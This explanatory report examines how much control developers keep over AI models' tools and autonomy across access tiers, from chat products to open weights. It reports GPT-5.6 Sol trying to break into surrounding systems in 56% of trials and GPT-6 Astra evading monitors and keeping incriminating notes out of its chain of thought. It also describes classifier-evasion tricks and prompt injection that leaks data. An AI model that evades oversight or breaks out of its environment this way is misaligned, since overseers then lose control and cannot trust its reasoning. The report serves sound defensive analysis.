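# How much control over an AI model's tools and autonomy each tier of access preserves

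## What are the tiers of access to an AI model, and what can a developer control?

An access tier is a way for the developer of an AI model to let other people use it. A company can put a model behind a chat window, sell other firms a connection to it, let customers train a private variant, show researchers more of its workings, or publish it as a file that anyone can download. The model may start out the same in each case, but the tiers differ in what the developer can still do once someone starts using it. Depending on the tier, the developer may be able to read requests, refuse some of them, decide which tools the model can operate, stop a job partway through, or shut out a customer who breaks the rules.

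For a model that only writes text, those powers mostly concern what it will and will not write. Many models now work as agents, which use tools and pursue a task over many steps with little human oversight. The same powers then also determine what the model can do in the world and how long it can work on its own.

### A model that answers and a model that acts

A language model is, for practical purposes, a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model and change it. To run it, they load the weights onto suitable chips and enter text, which is split into short pieces called tokens. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and a sampling rule picks one. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Running the model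 doesn't change the weights, and the only result is text on a screen.

Suppose someone asks such a model why a laptop's disk is full. The model lists the likely causes and suggests a command that would delete old log files, and the person decides whether to run it. If the same model is given a browser and a command line, a program around the model checks its output for tool requests written in an agreed format. The program runs the requested command, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. The model might next request a web search on whether the logs are safe to remove, then delete them, then check the free space. A job like this can take a few rounds or thousands, and the person may stop watching after the first.

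Engineers call the program around a model a scaffold. It feeds results to the model, runs its tool calls and keeps it going from step to step. The model's weights are the same with or without a scaffold, but only with one can its output delete files without anybody typing a command. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that an external service can execute an operation that the model could otherwise only describe, so testing the model by itself reveals only part of what the deployed system can do. The paper also cautions that extra resources do not always add danger, since they may be useless for the task or may help with monitoring. It adds that operators may widen a system's role over time, so its initial restrictions are incomplete evidence about later ones.

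The browser and the command line give a model affordances, the usual word for things it is able to do in its setting, such as browse, run code, spend money or keep working unattended. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) separates affordances from permissions, which are a system's authorisations to use them. In the laptop case, the command line is an affordance, and being allowed to delete files without asking first is a permission. The provider's control also depends on whose machine a tool runs on. The provider can restrict a provider-run tool directly because it runs on the provider's own computers. With a customer-run tool, the model only writes a request, and the customer's software, which the provider does not control, carries it out.

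Most people who build these systems never have access to the model's weights. They use a hosted model, which runs on machines controlled by its developer or a cloud partner. Their software sends requests to the model through an API (application programming interface), a set of rules for exchanging data between programs. A chat window also connects to a hosted model, but its scaffold is written by the model's developer, while API customers usually write their own.

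Tools let a model do more without changing its weights. Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on new examples, which changes its weights or adds a small extra set to them. Developers use fine-tuning for safety training, which makes a model decline harmful requests. A customer who can fine-tune a model can therefore change the same weights that produce its refusals. Distillation trains a second model on the first one's outputs, so that the second acquires some of the first one's abilities while the first stays unchanged.

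### Where the idea of tiers came from

When OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in 2019, it held back the larger versions at first, and people debated which research outputs a laboratory should share. The published schemes grew out of that debate. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, asked instead how a developer should structure other people's access to the technology. A model is a file that people can inspect and copy, but it is also a tool they can use. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file, which Shevlane compares to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

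Withholding pieces of the file works badly by comparison. Microsoft researchers, worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT, published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model couldn't produce text without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had full use of it. Shevlane concludes that no partial amount of this kind of knowledge is enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones.

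In this account, structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who can use the system, for what, and with which capabilities. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from bypassing the use controls by altering the model or building another like it. Use controls can be technical or procedural. A developer who doesn't want a model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, or could vet customers and turn away any who plan to offer diagnosis. Practice has changed considerably since Shevlane's main example, GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an API from 2020. OpenAI then wanted to stop customers from building an open-ended chatbot on the model, though it would probably have allowed a bot that answered only mathematics questions.

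*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out the scheme that later writers cite most often. Based on systems announced between 2018 and 2022, it has six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open. The scheme sorts systems by how much of them the developer releases, though staged release describes a timetable more than a form of access. Openness makes outside audits and research easier but makes risks harder to control. A leak can also move a model to a more open level before its developer intends. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after twelve days.

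Others refined the gradient. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) called the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy and pointed out that even among downloadable models, the risks and benefits depend on which components the developer publishes. Brammer (2023), in *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, used seven levels of access and rated six kinds of risk at each. One of these, "taking the human out of the loop", covered models that act on their own decisions or call other software without oversight. This is the closest any of the early schemes comes to addressing autonomy. But Brammer treats it as a danger that grows as access widens, so two customers at the same level get the same rating even if only one has connected the model to a command line.

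Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, sorted access by what a researcher does to the model. They read 66 safety papers, interviewed 12 researchers and identified five styles of access: sampling outputs, fine-tuning, inspecting the internals, modifying the internals, and "meta" access to things such as training data or related models. Having one style of access does not necessarily mean having another. For instance, a researcher might be able to switch off part of a model without being able to read the values in it. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, described access as a combination of which part of the model is used, how it is used and by which group of people. They warned that a single spectrum suggests a smooth progression that may not exist, and called the existing taxonomies provisional.

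Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) later made a correction in *Beyond Release*, pointing out that people cannot always use what a developer makes available. They divided the gap between availability and use into resourcing, technical usability and utility. Resourcing was an obstacle with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone could download the model, but by their figures, running it locally took at least eight high-end graphics processors, which cost about $200,000 before servers. A small distilled version of a DeepSeek model, by contrast, ran on a personal computer. A closed model can also be easier to use than an open one, because a good chat interface puts it within reach of a malicious user who could never have set up an open model.

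Most of these schemes date from 2022 and 2023, before agents were common, and access schemes have been slow to include tools. Bucknall and Trager's scheme has no category for them. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list seven levels of access, with a separate row for fine-tuning through an API, but no row distinguishes a model with tools from one without. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes the earlier schemes as decisions that a developer makes about its own interface. It proposes sorting access by the user's purpose instead (learning, exploration or frontier work), with regulators in charge of the tiers.

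### Five tiers, and one case between them

Five tiers cover most of what developers now offer. In a chat product, the developer runs the model, writes the interface and scaffold, and chooses all the tools. With a tool-enabled API, the developer keeps the weights, but the customer can write the scaffold and attach its own tools. A fine-tuning service also lets the customer upload training examples to create a private variant of a closed model, which the provider still hosts.

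The fourth tier is hosted research access, in which the developer gives selected outsiders more access than the public gets but keeps the model on machines it controls. Access is usually described as black-box (outputs only), grey-box (some internal values, such as the probabilities behind each token), or white-box (all internals, including the weights or their equivalent). A separate scale proposed for evaluators has levels AL1 to AL3. Some testers receive a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, so that they can measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

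The last tier is full access to the weights. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that people can use such a model, tamper with it and share it without limit.

The five tiers are not in a strict order. One customer may use several at once, and a researcher who can examine a model's internals in depth may have signed stricter terms than any fine-tuning customer. Verified-user programmes also cut across the tiers. They give vetted people or organisations a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets, often through the same API.

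Running a closed model on a customer's own machines fits none of the five tiers. Some customers need this, for example because they cannot count on a network connection; Shevlane gives the case of self-driving cars. The customer then possesses the hardware that holds the weights, as after a public download, but the developer relies on encryption, disguised code or tamper-resistant hardware to stop the customer from reading or altering them. The developer can still choose who receives the model and issue a licence key that expires, but it cannot monitor use as it could on its own servers. Shevlane called control in this setting an "uphill struggle". The arrangement falls somewhere between the hosted tiers and full weights, depending on how well these protections work.

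### Seven control levers

A tier's name is a poor guide to what the developer can do when something goes wrong, so it helps to list the developer's powers. There are seven, called control levers here.

| Control lever | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| See use | Records requests and answers and can read them | After a fraud comes to light, staff search the logs for the account that wrote the emails |
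| Screen use | Checks requests or answers and blocks some | A filter holds back an answer that contains working malware |
| Choose tools | Decides which tools the model can operate and how far each one reaches | The model can search the web but has no command line |
| Cap use | Limits requests, spending or running time | An unattended job stops after one hour |
| Know the user | Establishes who is asking | A laboratory proves its identity before it gets a model with fewer refusals in biology |
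| Change the model | Retrains or replaces the version in service | The developer finds a dangerous flaw and moves every user to a corrected version |
| Withdraw access | Closes an account or takes the model offline | A customer who sends spam loses its API key |

Developers used most of these controls well before agents arrived. OpenAI put rate limits on its image generator DALL·E 2. Google's Vision API could recognise the faces of certain celebrities, and Google restricted which customers could use the feature. Meta took down the public demonstration of its language model Galactica within three days, after critics pointed to risks such as disinformation. Between them, Shevlane and Solaiman describe some form of six of the seven controls. The newer one is choosing tools, and Stix and colleagues come closest to a rule for it. They say a developer should ask whether the task needs the affordance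 at all, list the actions it would make possible, and then grant the fewest permissions that will do the job.

These controls depend on one another. A developer must be able to see how a model is being used to screen that use from its own side of the connection. Withdrawing access works only as well as the developer can identify its users, because closing an account achieves little if the same person can open another. Shevlane recommends query quotas as a defence against distillation, which needs a great many outputs from the original model. Quotas can also limit an agent's autonomy, because an agent built on a hosted model needs a new response from that model for each new step. If the responses stop, the agent can't plan further, wherever its tools run, although a command already under way will finish.

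### Limits in the weights, in the software and in the contract

A lever is a power to act. Developers use levers to set limits, and how a limit fails depends on where it is implemented. For example, a developer can implement a rule against writing malware by training the model to refuse, placing a filter between the model and the user, or forbidding malware in the terms of service. Chat products usually combine all three, and a user who meets a refusal may not know which one produced it.

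A model's trained refusal to carry out certain requests is stored in its weights, so it stays with every copy of the model and works even when the developer can't see the conversation. People can defeat it by jailbreaking, which means finding a prompt that the training did not prepare the model for, or by retraining the model until the refusal weakens. Jailbreaking requires only the ability to send the model text, while retraining requires a way to change the weights, which a fine-tuning service may provide to customers who never hold a copy of them.

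A filter is an external safeguard, a term that also covers monitors and account rules. It operates outside the model and doesn't change the weights, so a provider can update it for every user of the hosted model without retraining. Attackers get past filters by disguising their requests or the model's outputs. Combining filters with a safety-trained model helps, but Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that attackers still succeeded at a high rate. Filters can also block too little or too much. Solaiman notes that Stable Diffusion's filter mainly caught sexual images and let gore through, and that blocking sensitive topics can block whole identity groups. A filter protects only the copy of the model it is attached to, so someone who runs the weights elsewhere can leave it out.

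Shevlane's scheme groups trained refusals and separate filters as software-level controls. This grouping causes no problems when outsiders can change neither. But a customer who fine-tunes the model changes its weights, which hold the trained refusals, while the provider's filter keeps running in front of the altered model. How much safety remains depends on how much of the original safety was in the weights.

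Terms of service take effect only after misuse, if the developer learns of the breach, can tell who committed it and thinks the case worth pursuing. A hosted provider can enforce its terms by closing the account, but a developer who has published the weights can do little except take legal action. Meta's licence for Llama 2, for instance, forbade people to train other models on its output, but the model still produces text that they can use for training. The BigScience research group released its open model BLOOM under a licence with rules on how people may use it, and Stable Diffusion carried a similar one. Solaiman judges that such licences are hard to enforce once people can download the model, because nobody can fully monitor what they do with it, and that going to court takes time and money even when the breach is plain.

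## What can a developer enforce in a chat product that it runs itself?

In a chat product, almost everything after the user presses Enter happens on machines the developer runs or rents. The same is true of a hosted agent, such as a coding assistant whose tools run on the developer's servers. The developer can therefore use all seven control levers at once. Most of them depend on requests passing through the developer's systems, so this section follows one request along the whole route.

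### One request from login to log file

Suppose the owner of a web shop asks a hosted agent to check her login page for security holes and repair any it finds. Most hosted agents have some version of the stages below for handling such a request, though companies arrange them differently, and some merge stages or run them at the same time.

Software first checks the shop owner's account to see who is logged in, which plan she pays for and how much of her allowance is left. The developer can cap her use at this point, or keep her out if it has closed her account. It can also set how cautious the model will be with her. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of help with hacking to accounts that the company rates as higher risk. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company trained the model to apply this adjustable boundary. The shop owner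 can't edit her own risk rating, though she may be able to open a second account.

The software then puts the developer's hidden instructions, usually called a system prompt, in front of her message. They describe the product, list the tools and set rules of behaviour. She can't delete them, but she can write a message that contradicts them. Because the model receives both as text, a system prompt is a weak limit on its own.

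The developer can also screen inputs. A classifier, usually a smaller AI system that sorts text into allowed and disallowed, checks each request before the model answers. A request to look for security holes may trigger it, since an intruder and a shop owner would word the request alike. The owner can rephrase her request, but she can't turn the classifier off or change its threshold.

If the request passes, the model may still refuse it because of its safety training. The user can try a jailbreak, but she can't retrain the model or bring back a version that the developer has retired. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves about one request in twelve for other safeguards to catch.

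The agent needs a tool to inspect the login page, so it sends a request to a gateway, a program that checks whether the product offers this tool and whether the call stays within its limits. The tool then runs in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment with its own files and a restricted network connection. The developer decides which sites the sandbox can reach and how long a command may run. The owner can restrict the agent further, for instance by not connecting her email, but she can't loosen the developer's limits. Customers who attach their own tools take over this stage.

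An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. The system also records the exchange. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms. It has promised not to train new models on this data and to log every time a person looks at it.

Some misuse shows up only across many requests, so staff and automated tools later search the records for such patterns. Their findings can lead to a closed account or a retrained classifier. The shop owner has no part in this review and may never learn that it happened.

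### How a classifier decides, and what it costs

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed figures on the classifiers Anthropic uses to screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company's earlier design used one classifier for the request and another for the answer, and attackers exploited their separation. They could scatter a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and ask the model to reassemble it. They could also have the model refer to chemicals as food flavourings, so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the question.

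The team's remedy was an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the question while the model is still writing. The classifier roughly halved the rate at which attackers found serious vulnerabilities, but it cost 50% more to run.

To reduce computation, the team added a much lighter test that runs first. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies these by learned coefficients and adds up the results, which gives a score for how harmful the exchange looks so far. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. In the paper's worked example, it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The system averages the score over recent tokens so that a single odd word doesn't trigger further checks.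 If the average exceeds a threshold, the system passes the exchange to a full classifier built from a small Claude model. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. An ordinary customer of a hosted model could not build such a probe, because the activations stay on the host's machines.

Anthropic ran this system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% of requests. The first published version had refused 0.38% of requests and added 23% to computing costs. The table compares four designs that the team tested. Its first row shows a later build of the older design, with a refusal rate below 0.38%.

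| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The 0.05% includes both correct and mistaken refusals, so mistaken refusals make up at most 0.05% of traffic. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. Nobody got detailed answers to all eight. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it sounds, because bounty hunters also failed to get all eight answers from the design in the third row, yet expert testers outside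 the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, which work across most questions in a field. The testers needed considerable effort and automated tools to find them.

Attackers who get past a filter may also receive a worse answer. Cunningham and colleagues tested two disguising attacks on Claude Opus 4 using advanced science questions. The model's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The gap worried the team because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that worsen the answers less.

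### Claude Fable 5 and its weaker stand-in

Anthropic used much broader filters when it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The model's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation. When one fires, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the product tells the user. Anthropic argues that an answer from a good but weaker model is far better for the user than a refusal. At launch, the classifiers fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

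That figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% above, because a session can hold many requests and the Fable classifiers cover more subjects. Anthropic also set them to block too much, which *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a safety margin. They stop requests that are probably harmless so that a disguised harmful one is less likely to get through. They also stop ambiguous requests, and Anthropic's example is searching for security vulnerabilities. The shop owner would probably get her answer from the weaker model, even if her reasons were good.

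The margin in biology was at first so wide that it covered almost every question. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules to spell out benign uses and retrained it. This cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Since that update in August, Fable has been able to answer many more questions about symptoms or lab results. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

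Anthropic also offers the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity classifiers, to a small group of vetted organisations. The difference between the two products is therefore their external safeguards, which the company can tighten or loosen for one group of users without changing them for everyone else.

Anthropic soon had to repair one of these filters. In June, researchers at Amazon reported prompts that led Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new classifier. By 30 June, the classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also raised more false alarms in ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't expect any filter to be perfect. Its outside bounty hunters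 found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing before launch, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

Fable's users could see when a weaker model had answered them, but *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also covertly restricted Fable's use for AI research, which affected about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic made the limits visible after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". The case shows that a host can make an answer worse without refusing, and that the user has no record of her own that would prove it.

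### Limits on what an agent does

Content filters look for dangerous text, but an agent can do damage with text that looks ordinary, such as a command that deletes the wrong folder. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it added a monitor for unauthorised actions, which it runs on all outside use of the model that involves tools. Classifiers check the model's actions and its chain of thought (the working notes it writes before it acts), and stop activity that appears to exceed what the user authorised. In ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the task continues, while on the API the task stops. OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks.

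Such monitoring takes a lot of computing power. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* put the amount at roughly 20% of what the monitored work needs. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* explains that the figure reflects internal research and that OpenAI does not pass the cost on to customers.

The monitor also relies on the model's chain of thought to reveal misbehavior. OpenAI found that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. However, Astra also seems to misbehave less. In simulations with very hard or impossible hacking tasks, run without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of trials,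 while Astra never did.

A stricter method is to allow only the actions on a list. For example, an AI system might prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of creams. At first, a physician would approve every prescription before the patient received it. Once the system had a good record, the physician would review its decisions afterwards, and later check only a sample. The list of creams would stay the same while the system gained more freedom to act without prior approval.

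A classifier has to recognise each harmful request, including ones nobody foresaw. With a closed list that excludes opioids, a patient who misleads the system can get the wrong acne treatment but not an opioid. Few general agents could work this way, because people use them largely for tasks that nobody listed in advance.

### Stopping a run and closing an account

The developer can also stop the model, since it runs on the developer's machines. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. This figure is for OpenAI's own research workloads, such as training and evaluation runs, not for customers' chats or agents. It also excludes the time it takes to notice a problem.

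OpenAI has automated part of that first step for research models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, which summarises OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, reports that if one of these models reaches the internet, the system automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work. The most capable research models also stop if Control Room fails.

On 12 June, three days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. US export controls required it to block foreign nationals from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could switch the models off for everyone, but it couldn't block only foreign nationals because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

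Developers also ban individual accounts, sometimes only after harm has begun. In threat reports since 2024, OpenAI has described accounts that it banned for using ChatGPT in covert influence campaigns, some of them Russian or Iranian. A ban doesn't remove articles or comments that the operators have already posted, and it doesn't stop the parts of a campaign that they run without ChatGPT.

### What people do with the answers

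These controls restrict the model or the account, but not what a person does with the answer. Even if the model has no command line, the user can copy a command it suggests and run it by hand. Restricting tools still hinders an attack that needs thousands of quick steps, because a person has to carry out each one. It does little when the attacker needs only one good explanation. In that case the developer has to rely on refusals and filters, which are often based only on the wording of the request.

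The man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump building on 1 January 2025 had worked on the plan with ChatGPT. In the talk *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) attributed this to the ease of using the chat window, not to the model itself. Solaiman also asked the audience who had used a language model through a text box and who had hosted one using Python, and far fewer had hosted one.

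A chat product gives the developer the most control over each request, but its simple interface also attracts far more people than a file of weights does, including some who mean harm. This is a good reason not to treat chat as the low-risk end of the scale. However, the argument is about how many people use the product, and the Cybertruck case can't show how much difference the model made, because the attacker might have found the same information with a search engine.

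The number of users also makes oversight harder. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. If each of them sent only one request a week, a filter that refused one in 2,000 would produce 350,000 refusals a week, and somebody would have to separate the mistakes from the real attempts at misuse. Solaiman notes that a provider with millions of queries a day can't tighten its filters without making the product useless for legitimate customers. Meaningful monitoring is harder still in languages with little training data, so adding such a language can bring in new users whom the developer is less able to oversee.

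## What changes when customers connect the model to their own tools?

In a chat product, the developer's software checks each tool call and then runs it. An API customer can use its own software for this instead. The developer still runs the model, so it can screen requests and close the account, but the customer chooses the tools, sets their permissions and decides how long the model keeps working.

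### The tool-call loop

A language model only produces text, so connecting it to a tool takes an agreement about what certain pieces of text mean. OpenAI's guide to function calling uses a weather service as an example, and the exchange has five steps:

1. The customer's software sends the user's question about the weather in Paris, along with a written description of a tool called get_weather. The description gives the tool's purpose and the inputs it takes, in this case a location.
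2. The model returns a tool call, which is a short structured text with the tool's name and the input "Paris". Nothing has happened outside the model yet.
3. The customer's software reads the call and decides what to do with it. It can look up the weather, ask a person for approval, change the city or ignore the call.
4. The software sends a second request, which contains everything so far plus a result, such as 25 degrees.
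5. The model answers the question or returns another call, in which case the steps repeat.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same loop for Claude. The customer's program keeps running tools and sending back results as long as the model's responses end in a tool call. It stops when the model gives a final answer, refuses or reaches a length limit. The loop that keeps an agent going can therefore be a few lines of the customer's code.

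The provider sees only the text of the tool's description, the proposed call and the reported result. In the weather example, OpenAI can't tell whether the software got 25 from a weather service or somebody typed it in. The description may also be false, and Claude never receives the code behind a customer's tool. If a customer says a tool sends a reminder when it actually deletes a file, the model will propose the call based on that description.

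The provider also decides which of the model's internal values the customer can see, such as the probability of each token. If it doesn't return those probabilities, the customer can only estimate them by sending the same request many times.

The provider can read each call before the customer's software acts on it, because the call comes from the provider's machines. A classifier can therefore block a command that would plainly erase a disk, and OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions can stop an API task at this point. Screening helps much less with a call such as "run job 7", because the customer's software determines what job 7 is.

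Customers can limit the model through the same interface by offering it only some of the tools at a given step or restricting an input to a fixed list of values. OpenAI also advises leaving out inputs that the software already knows. For instance, if the customer's code supplies the order number to a refund tool, the model can't pick the wrong order. Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, found that they could make GPT-4 assistants execute arbitrary function calls. A customer who needs a firm limit is therefore safer enforcing it in the code that runs the call than in the instructions to the model.

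### Whose machine runs the tool

Anthropic runs a tool that lets Claude write and run programs in a container, a kind of sandbox on Anthropic's machines. According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, the container has one processor, about 5 gigabytes of memory and no internet access. The system stops any call that runs too long, and the container expires 30 days after it is created. Anthropic's computers enforce these limits, so they hold whatever the model writes.

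Anthropic also runs the loop for such tools. A single request can set off several searches or programs before the customer gets an answer, and the loop pauses after a fixed number of rounds. The customer's software can then send the paused response back to let the model continue. The customer can check the work during the pause, but can also write software that resumes every time.

OpenAI lets customers loosen the network restriction on its own containers. According to OpenAI's guide to its command-line tool, a hosted container starts with no outbound network access, and commands run without administrator rights. A customer's administrator can approve a list of web domains, and a request that names any other domain fails. OpenAI warns that an approved domain can be used to steal data. An attacker could hide instructions in a file or web page that the model reads (prompt injection) and have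 the model send data to a site on the list.

The same tool can also run on the customer's machine. Microsoft's *Use the shell tool with the Azure OpenAI Responses API*, which covers OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud, describes both modes. In hosted mode, the cloud service creates and manages the container. In local mode, the customer executes the model's commands and returns the results. If the model writes a command to download a program from an unfamiliar site, the download fails in a hosted container unless the customer has approved the site. In local mode, whether the same command works depends entirely on the customer's network. OpenAI can only advise local users to run commands in a sandbox, block dangerous ones and keep a log.

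Anthropic reports that the vast majority of its tool-use traffic goes to tools that customers define and run themselves. It also publishes ready-made descriptions for some customer-run tools, including a command line, a text editor and a browser. Anthropic can't restrict what these tools reach, but it trained Claude on thousands of successful uses of these exact descriptions, so Claude calls the tools more reliably than a customer's own equivalents.

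Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, falls between the two arrangements when it runs on a customer's computer. Anthropic writes the scaffold, and the customer chooses a permission mode, which determines whether the agent needs a person's approval before it acts. One mode skips all approval prompts except those for a few actions that no mode approves automatically. Anthropic tells people who use this mode to run the agent inside a container or virtual machine, because nothing else would protect the system from a mistake. A customer who wants to remove the remaining prompts can write a different scaffold around the same model.

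One agent can have both tools that run in Anthropic's container and tools that run on the customer's computer. Anthropic warns that Claude may then confuse the two computers and act as if a file on one existed on the other. The combination also weakens the provider's restrictions. If Anthropic's container has no internet access but the customer's command line does, the agent can download what it needs through the command line.

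### An agent that runs for ten days

Suppose a software company wants an agent to maintain its code. The company gives the agent a command line and internet access on one of its servers, tells it to update old libraries and repair whatever breaks, and leaves it to work for ten days. The numbers in this example are illustrative, except for the prices.

If each round takes 30 seconds, 10 for the model's response and 20 for the command, the agent makes 28,800 model calls in ten days. Each request has to include the earlier conversation because the model retains nothing between calls. If the scaffold trims that conversation to an average of 50,000 tokens and the model writes 500 tokens per call, the job uses 1.44 billion input tokens and 14.4 million output tokens.

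Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives the base price of Claude Fable 5.1 as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, the input costs $14,400 and the output $720, which is $15,120 in total, or about 53 cents a call. The real bill would be lower because most of each request repeats earlier text, and Anthropic has cut its price by 75% for text the model has already processed.

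The provider can limit requests, tokens or spending, or close the account. The table shows what each measure would do to this job.

| Provider's measure | Effect on the job |
|---|---|
| 60 requests an hour | The work takes 20 days |
| 100 million input tokens a day | The agent stops after 16 hours and 40 minutes each day, and the work takes just over 14 days |
| $1,000 in total | The agent stops after about 1,900 calls, in its sixteenth hour |
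| Closed account | The agent gets no more responses, though a command already under way finishes |

The first two measures only slow the agent down. The spending limit stops it, but the agent can still do a lot of damage in 1,900 calls. One command can alter ten thousand files, or install a program that runs every night without further calls to the model. A cap on calls limits how often the agent can plan its next step, but the number of calls is a poor measure of how much the agent changes.

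A limit on running time is harder to apply, because the provider receives 28,800 separate requests that don't have to be labeled as one job. The scaffold could save its notes to a file and open a new conversation every hour. The provider would see 240 conversations of 120 calls each, and would have to link them by account to discover that one agent had been working for ten days. The provider also can't tell whether a person approved each command, because software that approves everything automatically returns the same kind of result as an engineer who reads the command first.

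The company's staff also decide what the agent can reach from the server. If they leave the customer database password there, the agent can use it, and the provider has no setting that removes it. The staff can also make the scaffold restart after every error.

Customers can also change models. Suppose the provider closes the account at the end of the fifth day, after 14,400 calls. The code, the notes and a copy of the conversation are on the company's server, so the scaffold can send its next request to another developer's model or to an open-weight one. The replacement may do the job less well, particularly if its training did not include the same tool descriptions, but the agent keeps its permissions and its half-finished work. The effect of withdrawing access therefore depends partly on how good the alternative models are.

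### Rules for machines the provider can't configure

Providers use their contracts to cover some of what they can't enforce technically. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives examples of prohibited uses of agents, including monitoring people's online activity without notice or consent, overwhelming servers with traffic, running commands that try to gain higher privileges on a system, and managing multiple accounts that evade detection. If Anthropic suspects a violation, its *Usage Policy* allows it to warn the customer, slow or limit their use, or suspend or end their access.

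Parts of the policy prescribe how the customer builds its system. When a model recommends a medical treatment or helps decide on a loan, a qualified person must review the recommendation before anyone relies on it. The rules for high-risk physical equipment are stricter. A qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it at any time, and a controller that doesn't depend on the model's output must enforce limits such as speed and force. The machine must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services.

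With that last rule in place, Anthropic could stop a machine safely by cutting off the model, but only if the customer's engineers had built the mechanism properly. Anthropic can't check that from the text that passes through its API. The rule also doesn't cover code on a server. In the ten-day example, a nightly program that the agent had installed would keep running after the model stopped responding.

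### What the provider keeps

A provider needs records to enforce its rules after the fact, and OpenAI and Anthropic have opposite defaults for keeping them. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days unless it has approved a customer for an exemption. Under Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company does not keep conversation content by default, except for its Fable and Mythos models, which require 30-day retention. The API returns an error if an organisation without the required retention sends a request to Fable 5.

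Anthropic and OpenAI both make exceptions to their promises of zero retention. Anthropic may keep an exchange for up to two years if its automated systems flag it. OpenAI keeps images that appear to show child sexual abuse so that staff can review them. It can also withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers, after written notice, when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that classifiers have flagged. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the retained data stays with the cloud provider.

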